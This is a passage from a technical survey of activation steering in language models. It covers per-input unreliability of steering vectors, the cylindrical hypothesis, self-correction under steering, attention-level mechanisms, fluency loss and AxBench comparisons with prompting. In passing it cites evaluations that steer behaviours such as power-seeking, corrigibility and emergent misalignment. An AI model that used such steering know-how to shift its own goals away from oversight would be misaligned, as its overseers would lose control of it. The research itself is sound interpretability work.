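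If attributes lie on curves, a single probe can detect an attribute along a whole curve even though the best steering direction changes from point to point. These experiments hardly test that, because the steering changes were so small that a curve would have looked nearly straight.

The belief account predicts that adding a fixed vector will change the answer most where the model is undecided, and uncertain errors did change far more easily than confident ones. But random vectors showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so it is not specific to beliefs. The account has more difficulty explaining the answers about Norlandia. Gemma's hidden states distinguish invented places from real ones almost perfectly, yet the model usually names a capital for the invented ones. Either this information is not a belief in the relevant sense, or the belief has little influence on the answer.

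The sceptics' claim that detection does not guarantee control still holds. Results from Gemma also give some support to their claim that very different vectors can have the same effect. Sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet had about 70% of its effect. But most of the length of Gemma's vector seems to lie in directions that neither detect sentiment nor change it, much like the null-space components that Venkatesh and Kurapath described. After a moderate correction for variance, the cosines rose to as much as 0.50 and 0.64, so the vectors had looked unrelated mainly because of components that had little to do with sentiment.

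## Why one steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A vector with a good average effect can still fail on many single inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this input by input. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it seeks power or accepts changes to its goals. For each set, they computed a mean difference in activations at the answer letter, (A) or (B), and added it to the model's activations on new questions from the same set, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength. A positive slope means the vector works on that question, a slope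 near zero means it has little effect, and a negative slope means it shifts the model towards the other answer.

The slopes varied widely in every set, and in several sets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. The slopes clustered around one positive value for some behaviours, such as accepting a neutral change of goals, but formed two clusters for others, such as short-sightedness about rewards. In some sets, one of the two clusters was below zero.

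The answer format explains some of these double clusters. Suppose a vector raises the answer that shows the behaviour by 1 logit but also raises "Yes" over "No" by 1.5. Where "Yes" shows the behaviour, the total is +2.5, and where "No" shows it, the total is −0.5. The average is +1, yet the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found such biases towards "Yes" or "No" and towards (A) or (B). The biases accounted for much of the variation in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. They had balanced the training data, which removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" from the vector, but later layers can still turn what remains into a push towards "Yes".

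The sets that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat were mostly also hard to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Perhaps both models represent the same behaviours badly, or the questions have flaws that affect any model. Tan and colleagues left this open, but suggested that the unsteerable sets might be too small or of low quality, that they might mix several behaviours, or that the models might not represent these behaviours linearly.

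They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the plain prompts usually still worked, though less strongly on average, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer worse when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This tendency was weak, but it is a problem for users because they mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

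### Signs of a reliable vector

Braun looked for properties of the training data that predict a vector's reliability. He used 36 sets from the same collection and the same Llama model, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. The vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

One predictor was how well the training differences agree in direction. Each question gives one difference between two hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If they all have the same length L, the length of the average is

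‖v‖ = L × (average cosine between each difference and v)

In the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable sets, it was more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

The other predictor was how well the two classes of hidden state separate along the vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index d′, the absolute value of Cohen's d for the classes' positions along it. If the classes' averages are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 0.25, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With the same averages but standard deviations of 1, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

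Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which the vector backfired. The correlation with effect size is partly a result of the method. When the differences point in different directions, they cancel and leave a short vector, and Braun added each vector without rescaling it. A short vector has a weak effect even if it points the right way. The correlation with backfiring is better evidence, because changing a vector's length changes the size of its effect much more readily than its sign.

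Braun then tried seven types of training prompt, made by appending the answer, prepending an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, prepending five worked examples, or combining these changes. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no prompt type was clearly best, and a set that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation in steerability across sets was above 0.8. Across individual questions, it was much lower, and for some pairs it was negative.

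Braun concludes from this that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it. If no single direction approximated the behaviour well, the training differences would indeed disagree, the classes would overlap and the vectors would often backfire. But bad labels would produce the same results even if the behaviour were perfectly linear. Suppose every correctly labelled difference equals the same vector b, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. The mislabelled differences equal −b, so the steering vector is 0.75b − 0.25b = 0.5b, and its average cosine with the differences is 0.5. The vector still points in exactly the right direction, but if a quarter of the test labels are wrong too, it will appear to backfire on a quarter of the test questions.

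Label errors alone could explain the worst sets only if they affected nearly half of the questions, which seems unlikely. A more plausible explanation is that the behaviour is badly defined. For example, a set about short-sightedness might mix impatience for rewards with indifference to long-term harm, and a model might represent the two along different directions. Braun's seven prompt types cannot rule this out, because all seven used the same questions and labels.

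The answer format can also lower the agreement between differences. When Braun took hidden states at the answer letter, every difference included the difference between "A" and "B", which points one way for half the questions and the opposite way for the rest. If this part is perpendicular to the part due to the behaviour and four times as long, the average cosine between each difference and the mean difference is 1/√17, or about 0.24, however linear the behaviour is.

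Prompts with an instruction and no appended answer avoid this problem, because both versions end in the same token. With these prompts, the differences agreed so well that for most sets a vector from ten questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Steering was no more reliable. This is the study's most telling result, because the agreement changed while the behaviour stayed the same. The agreement may mean little, since every question in a set received the same pair of instructions. The test questions also kept the original format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format. Even so, close agreement between training differences seems to be at most a sign that a behaviour is steerable, not a cause of it.

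Braun also fitted linear classifiers, which separated the two classes with little overlap even in the least steerable sets. This result doesn't show whether the behaviours are linear, because he fitted each classifier to 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on the same states. With fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

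Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same experiments. They acknowledged that the training data might simply have failed to produce differences with a consistent direction. The thesis also presents its findings as correlations, not proof of a cause. Whatever the cause, the correlations are useful as a warning sign before steering a model.

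Researchers have since looked for other signs that predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares several measures of separation with steerability at each layer, and *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether geometry predicts how strongly one must add a sparse autoencoder's direction to change the output. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tries to predict from the hidden states whether steering will succeed before the model finishes its reply.

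### Overlapping concepts and the cylinder

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that concepts are directions but let these directions overlap, as in superposition. They add the claim that the overlap determines, separately for each input, how easily a steering vector triggers its concept.

Take one prompt, the model's ordinary answer to it, and a fluent answer that expresses the concept. In an idealised space where every point stands for one output, the arrow from the first answer to the second is the axis for that prompt. Gao and colleagues write it as a sum over all concepts that have to change:

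v_d = α_1·a_1 + α_2·a_2 + … + α_n·a_n

where each a_i is a concept's direction and α_i the amount of change. In two dimensions, let the axis be (4, 0), made up of (3, 1) for the target concept and (1, −1) for everything else. The sideways parts, 1 and −1, cancel. They must, because the sum lies on the axis.

The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are equally long, and both are 14 degrees off the axis. The first leans towards the target concept and should trigger it early, while the second leans towards the other concepts and should delay or suppress it. With more dimensions, a vector can lean in many directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise in a plane at right angles to the axis. The cylinder is named for this axis and the plane around it, and its "sensitive sectors" are the favourable directions within the plane. Each prompt has its own axis and plane, so the same vector can lean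 towards the target concept on one prompt and away from it on another.

According to the hypothesis, anyone who knows the axis and the steering vector can predict the amount of lean by calculating the sideways part, which here has length 0.5, but they can't predict whether the lean will help. If the target concept were (3, −1) and the rest (1, 1), the axis would still be (4, 0), but the favourable side would be reversed. Even predicting the amount requires finding the prompt's axis, which takes a second run with an instruction that makes the model express the concept.

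The claim of unpredictability is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher who knew the target concept's direction could work out the favourable side for any prompt with a known axis. In the example and in general, the favourable side is the one on which the target's own sideways part lies, because the sideways parts of all the other concepts together must exactly cancel the target's. The paper's proof leaves out this constraint and allows the other concepts' combined part to be larger or smaller than the target's. Under the hypothesis, the target's direction is the same for every prompt, so data from many prompts might reveal it.

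Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, and found similar results with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one experiment, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector. The concept appeared only at greater strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. Both effects agree with the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would have both effects anyway. If the vector is 60 degrees off the axis, removing the whole sideways part halves its length. A fair test would restore the original length after each cut.

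In a second experiment, the researchers mapped the space around individual prompts. They trained steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a chosen answer, then used the main directions in which these vectors varied to define an axis and a plane. They measured a loss that falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable. Some sides of the axis had consistently lower losses than others. The average loss varied by 0.51 around the plane, compared with 0.07 when the axis and plane were chosen at random. It varied by 6.05 along the axis, so the side mattered far less than the distance along the axis. The random control shows that the mapping procedure alone does not produce the pattern. But the pattern is not specific evidence for the cylinder, because a smooth function generally has a better side and a worse side in any plane to which it is sensitive.

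The third and most direct test checked whether prompts with similar axes need similar strengths before the concept appears, as they should if similar axes implied similar favourable sides. Across all pairs of prompts for the same concept, the correlation between the similarity of the axes and the gap between the strengths was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, which also counts against any method that chooses a strength by looking up similar prompts. But noise can also produce a correlation near zero, and the researchers measured each strength from short replies of at most 32 tokens.

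The hypothesis could also explain Braun's two predictors. If the training differences agree, different prompts probably have similar axes, so one vector can follow most of them. Separation measures only the distance between the classes along the vector, not the lean. Gao and colleagues therefore expect separation to be the poorer predictor, and they cite a study in which it did not consistently track steering results.

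### Self-correction while the push continues

In a longer reply, a model can also partly undo the effect of steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while adding a sparse autoencoder's direction for an unrelated topic at every token. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions, it wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

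Another language model split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In about half of these (3.8% of all replies), the last attempt scored higher than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour does not depend on sparse autoencoders. These figures leave out replies that drift back to the question without an explicit restart.

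Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, so restarts can be explained without supposing that the model detects the disturbance in its hidden states. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic replies written under steering and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. If anything, steering interferes with the correction.

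A second control concerns what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences might keep it on topic without any further resistance to the vector. For 447 self-corrections, the researchers compared three kinds of text written under steering:

| Text | Average score for relevance |
|---|---|
| Reply with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of relevant text written without steering | 30.4 |
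| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Relevant context raised the score by 21.8 points, a little under half of the 45.8-point difference between the first and last rows. McKenzie and colleagues do not settle what explains the rest. The wording of a correction may be especially good context, or the act of correcting may engage other parts of the network.

Selection may also explain the difference between the last row and the others. The paper counts a reply as resistance only if the later attempt beat the first, so the texts in the last row seem to have been selected for success, whereas those in the other rows were fresh samples. Cutting each reply just after "Wait, I made a mistake!" and sampling new continuations under steering would remove this selection effect.

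Some evidence points to a mechanism inside the network. Twenty-six autoencoder directions differed in activity between answers that matched their question and answers shuffled onto the wrong one. Setting these directions to zero lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random directions with similar activity did not lower it. On 20 new questions the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but this was a drop of only 12 cases to 9, with about 240 replies per condition. About half of the 26 directions were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so the set does not cleanly detect irrelevant text.

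### An experiment to separate the explanations

Self-correction cannot explain the backfiring that Tan et al. and Braun measured, because they looked at the logits of a single answer token, before the model had written any text to correct. A simple shift in belief cannot explain it either. Such a shift changes probabilities most near even odds, but it would change the difference between two logits by the same amount and in the same direction on every question.

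In Braun's results for single questions, vectors for the same behaviour often failed on different questions when they came from different prompt types. If failure depended only on the question, these vectors should all fail on the same ones. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the combination of vector and input, as we would expect from both the cylindrical hypothesis and the accidental push towards "Yes".

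Researchers could test whether flawed data or unfavourable geometry causes the failures by building a vector from free-text examples, which don't involve answer letters. People would check that every example shows one narrowly defined behaviour. If the new vector rarely backfires, the old data caused the failures. If it still backfires often, researchers could then look for the most effective vector of the same length for each input on which it fails.

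If the cylindrical hypothesis is right, these individual vectors should share one component, the concept's own direction, mixed with different amounts of other concepts. A direction estimated from half of the inputs should then help correct the vector for the other half. If the attribute instead lies on a curve, the best vector should change gradually with the hidden state, so only inputs with similar hidden states should need similar vectors. Only the second pattern would support Braun's conclusion that the behaviour itself is not linear.

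## What an added vector does inside the network and why a strong one damages fluency

Whether a steering vector works on a given input depends on what the later layers do with the vector. The residual stream carries it to all of them, so it can affect the output directly, or indirectly by changing what the feed-forward blocks compute, what information attention copies, or which tokens attention copies from.

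### Routes through an attention head

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of adding one fixed vector to all the values, keys or queries of an attention head. Adding a vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, because the output is a weighted average of the values and the attention weights sum to one. Adding a vector to every key has no effect, because it changes a query's dot products with all the keys by the same amount, and softmax gives the same weights after such a shift.

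A vector q added to the queries does change where the head looks. If tokens i and j had weights w_i and w_j, their ratio becomes

(w_i / w_j) · exp(q · (k_i − k_j) / √d)

where k_i and k_j are the tokens' keys and d is the number of entries in a key. In "The film was not good", suppose that "not" has a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens share 0.2. If the added vector favours each of the others over "not" by 2 (after the division by √d), the ratio falls from 4 to 4 · e⁻², or 0.54. The weight of "not" drops to 0.35, and much less of the negation reaches "good".

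Ordinary steering changes the hidden state, and therefore the queries, keys and values together. The change to the keys then has some effect on attention, because the model rescales each token's state by that state's length before attention, so the same added vector v shifts some keys more than others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found in a case study of three models that steering worked mainly by changing what attention copies, and very little by changing which tokens it copies from.

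### Vectors trained for mathematics

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced how vectors that improve mathematical reasoning act inside a model. They froze the model's weights and trained one vector at one layer by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Adding a vector after the last layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six tests from 14% to 29%. Training all the weights raised it to 44%.

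No later layer can process such a vector, so it acts only on the logits. It mainly made "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of that gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step" and the gain was smaller. When that model always chose its most probable token, appending "Step" worked better than adding the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps changing the logits after the first word.

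A vector added one layer earlier still passes through an attention block and a feed-forward block. When the researchers made it bypass the attention block, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, the values of one attention head accounted for the rest, while changes to any head's queries or keys did little. This vector also affected more than the opening word. For example, it made the model more likely to write "calculations" in place of "solution", and to add line breaks and code comments.

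Vectors from still earlier layers caused shifts that changed direction as they passed through the network. In Qwen, the shift was almost the same for every token one layer later, then varied more between tokens, and became more uniform again towards the last layer. At each later layer, the shift was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer, so an early vector does not simply turn into a late one. Yet vectors from all layers except the last shifted the final hidden state in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. These vectors were trained to raise test scores, and vectors for tone may affect later layers differently.

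### Changing the answer or changing what the model works from

A vector can produce the right answer without changing the information from which the model would normally derive it. Shih and colleagues, whose translation vector worked only at 26 times the natural size, also built a task that distinguishes changing the answer from changing that information. They fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the hidden state but left the written text unchanged.

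If the model works from its hidden state, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of trials in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A push towards one fixed answer could not have produced that change.

Steering the same model with a vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads produced the intended next state 64% of the time. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the successful edit had used, so the vector may have produced that state without flipping the bit. But later layers could have converted the rest of the vector into the same information.

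Further tests suggest that a lasting change is less likely for translation and past-tense verbs. When the researchers subtracted the vector soon after adding it, its effect disappeared, so the early layers had not yet turned it into something the model could use once the vector was gone. Equally long vectors in other directions did little in Llama, but in Qwen three of them, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended vector. A long vector can therefore produce the right answer in Qwen without being specific to the task.

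### Attention drawn away from the prompt

A strong vector can also make the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-27B was steered with mean-difference vectors in its first 16 layers, all 313 replies passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 20% passed at strength 3 and 1% at strength 5. Standard measures can miss the start of this decline. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), another model rated replies as increasingly incoherent, but changes in perplexity did not fully match the decline, and an instruction-following test missed its early stages.

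Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, attribute part of the damage to a shift in attention. They steered only the queries, so that the formula above describes the whole effect on each head. In Llama 3.1 8B, with contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention weight. Steering moved weight from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one word problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

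A vector added to the queries acts only by changing attention, so preventing every change in attention would cancel its effect. Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the part of the vector that moves attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. For each head, they found the main directions in which the keys of the most attended tokens differed from those of the rest. They then removed these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk.

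| Test | Unsteered | Queries steered | Harmful part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Everyday reasoning | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| Following instructions | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Truthfulness (steered) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Corrigibility (steered, 1 to 4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |

The correction recovered 84% of the lost maths performance and kept nearly all of the intended effect, which is good evidence that the harmful and useful parts of these vectors are largely separate. When the model had to find facts hidden in 16,000-token texts, retrieval fell from 98% to 73% under ordinary query steering but only to 88% with the correction.

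The losses in the table are unusually severe because the researchers chose the strength that steered best, without regard to other abilities. The tests also measure reasoning and retrieval, not fluency, although a model that overlooks the price of the pizza is unlikely to write a sensible reply. Ordinary steering of the residual stream did even worse on maths, at 14%, but Luo and colleagues did not test how much of that loss comes from attention. If Cheng and colleagues' result holds for other attributes, preserving the model's attention patterns should weaken such steering only slightly.

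### Turning and lengthening a hidden state

Adding a vector to a hidden state usually turns the state and lengthens it. For example, if the state is (0, 4) and an attribute's direction is (1, 0), adding three times that direction gives (3, 4). The length grows from 4 to 5, and the cosine with the attribute rises from 0 to 0.6. Spherical steering, named for the sphere on which all states of one length lie, instead turns the state to the same angle and keeps its length at 4, which gives (2.4, 3.2). This turn also reduces the second entry, which stands for everything else the state encodes, from 4 to 3.2.

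The next block receives the same input from (3, 4) as from (2.4, 3.2), because the model first rescales a copy of the state to a standard size. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shows that, for small changes in general, rescaling removes any change in length alone and shrinks other changes in proportion to the state's length. Length matters when the block adds its output to the original, unscaled state. An output of (0, −1) turns (3, 4) by about 8 degrees and (2.4, 3.2) by about 11, so later blocks have more influence on the shorter state.

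Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six ways of combining the two changes. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, three quarters of the way through each network. Two of the methods were plain addition and plain addition with the original length restored. A third chose the added amount separately for each token to reach a target cosine γ. The others turned every state to the same γ, turned every state by the same angle, or combined a target γ with a chosen length:

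h' = β · r · (γs + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here r is the state's original length, s is the unit vector in the attribute's direction, and u is the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to s. Setting β = 1 gives spherical steering, and setting β = 1.2 also makes the state 20% longer.

Probes given only the direction of the hidden states detected the attributes about as well as probes given the full states, while probes given only the length did hardly better than chance. This supports steering by turning the states, but when their length was kept fixed, perplexity rose sharply at γ = 0.7. Lengthening the states by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. No larger increase was tested, so the best one may be above 20%.

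Later blocks rescale their input, so multiplying the state by 1.2 has the same effect as dividing everything they add afterwards by 1.2. This may help because a strongly turned state makes the last quarter of the network produce unhelpful outputs, which do less harm when they are smaller relative to the state. That explanation is simpler than Aparin and Gaintseva's, who suggest that a longer state has more capacity for information other than the attribute, even though lengthening leaves the proportions within the state unchanged.

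Changes in length don't fully explain the damage either. Restoring the original length after plain addition made little difference. Turning every state by the same angle, which also keeps the length, produced much higher perplexity than plain addition with the length restored. Adding a fixed vector turns a long state less than a short one, so the two methods distribute the change differently across tokens. Some of the damage may therefore come from turning states that plain addition would have barely turned.

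### How the output changes with steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how a mean-difference vector changes the output in a simplified model. Its hidden states go straight to the unembedding, it predicts its training data perfectly, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. Let M(z) be the average log probability of token z in contexts with the concept, minus its average in contexts without it. Since the vector is a difference between averages, it shifts the logits by the corresponding differences. Steering with strength α therefore gives

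p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Suppose the next word is "ecstatic", "happy" or something neutral, with M equal to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities change as follows:

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "happy" peaks and then declines. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises as steering gets stronger. Eventually the token with the highest M takes nearly all the probability, even from other words for the same concept. This would explain why a model steered hard towards emojis can end up writing a row of them.

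Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated the effect on cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, it rises by about

½ · α² · Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the loss. There is no term proportional to α because the model already predicts the training text as well as possible, so a small step in either direction initially costs almost nothing.

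In a real transformer, the loss eventually levels off as α grows. Each block rescales its input, so its output stays bounded while αv keeps growing in the residual stream. The final hidden state then points almost exactly along v, and the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

The researchers found these patterns in 11 language models. At a strength of 200, the vector for joy made "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" highly probable. The share of replies showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation became the most probable token and the replies broke down. This agreement only modestly supports the simplified model, because softmax would make the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall under almost any fixed shift in the logits, and any well-trained model should have a nearly flat minimum at α = 0.

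Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms performance, by which they mean the prediction of ordinary text. A model steered towards joy should predict ordinary text less well, even if it writes joyful letters very well. Aparin and Gaintseva's perplexity figures have the same limitation because they measure how well the steered models predict Wikipedia passages, not the quality of the text those models wrote.

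### How much of the damage is avoidable

Some change in the model's predictions is unavoidable. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a search for the desired behaviour with as little Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model as possible. PPLM's safeguards had a similar aim. For an attribute that a text either has or lacks, Bayes' rule gives the minimum. If a share P of the model's texts has the attribute, a model that always produces it must diverge from the original by at least

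log(1 / P)

This is 1.1 if a third of the texts have the attribute and 9.2 if only one in 10,000 does. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so over 100 tokens even the rare attribute requires an average of only 0.09 per token. That is less than the 0.19 in the earlier example, where the probability of "sleeps" rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Fluency doesn't suffer, because the ideal distribution only selects from texts the original model would have written. In principle, nearly all the damage is avoidable for any attribute that the model can already express fluently.

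A fixed vector usually will not reach this minimum, because the ideal change depends on the context. At moderate strength, it can still do little harm. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering lowered a fluency rating only from 4.16 to 3.98 out of 5. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a much larger loss, with an average coherence score of 49 under steering. Prompting the model for the same behaviours gave a score of about 88, so the behaviours can't explain most of that loss.

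Several changes to the method reduce the damage. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength to where each input lies among the model's usual hidden states, and reports coherent text without the collapse that a fixed strength can cause. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds the vector at only a random subset of tokens. It links repetition and high perplexity to strong steering and to changes that accumulate across tokens. Steering fewer tokens should limit this accumulation. The method also restores each state's original length, limits how far the state extends along the vector and penalises repeated words. The paper reports a consistent benefit from these measures.

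If part of the damage comes from leaving the manifold, later layers that discard unnatural components should help. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a modified transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code. Its fluency declined more slowly than an ordinary transformer's as steering became stronger, and at its best setting it also expressed the target concepts better. But the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

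Most of the fluency lost at moderate strengths therefore looks avoidable, though avoiding it sometimes requires something other than adding the same vector at every token. But when steering is so strong that αv dominates the final hidden state, the prompt has almost no influence on the next word. The strength at which coherence breaks down also depends on the attribute. In *Steering at the Source*, coherence broke down at lower strengths and more steeply when the vector pushed towards an extreme persona than when it pushed towards neutral replies.

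## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering could be weak because no single direction captures the attribute, as Braun concluded for the behaviours he tested, or because the usual methods fail to find a good direction. Prompting and fine-tuning are useful comparisons because a model that writes a cheerful letter on request must have some way of producing cheerfulness. If steering the same model falls short, a better direction might still work.

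### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It used two layers in each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from a public list of labels for autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods could learn from 144 texts, half with the concept and half without, and then had to work the concept into replies to ordinary instructions.

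A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but if any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, as with a fluent, relevant reply that omits the concept. For each vector, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to include the concept and placed it before the user's instruction.

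| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
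| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning small additions to its weights, while LoReFT learns edits to its hidden states. Prompting scored highest on average, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning, but even prompting scored only a little over half the maximum. The larger model was much better at following the prompts but no easier to steer with vectors.

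The most informative row is ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced. It learns one direction per concept, training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example texts. At test time it adds a vector, as mean-difference steering does. At layer 10 of the small model it scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so many concepts had a much better direction than the mean difference. At layer 31 of the larger model, however, its score was well under half that of prompting.

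Another method also trained a single vector to make the example texts more probable, but it averaged only 0.03. Unlike ReFT-r1, it did not fix the vector's length at one, which may have made a suitable strength hard to find. A low score can therefore result from details of the procedure. The probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the autoencoders, which extends the earlier finding about detection and control to far more concepts.

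### Autoencoder features with better labels

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders scored low partly because a language model had labeled their features poorly. When they instead chose, for each concept, the feature that best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering became slightly worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained better results by starting from human labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in a post and looked for the tag that this frequency predicted best. They dropped rare tags, removed features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They then steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing a feature's activity at a high value, which they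 chose separately for each feature.

Steering scores on several forums came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below the prompting score. Steering nearly matched prompting when rated only on the presence of the concept. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the gain did not come only from clearer labels.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original paper, which used other concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have improved too. The procedure also finds concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature, whereas a user starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. The rebuttal shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but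 not that most requests have such a feature.

### What a prompt can change that a fixed vector cannot

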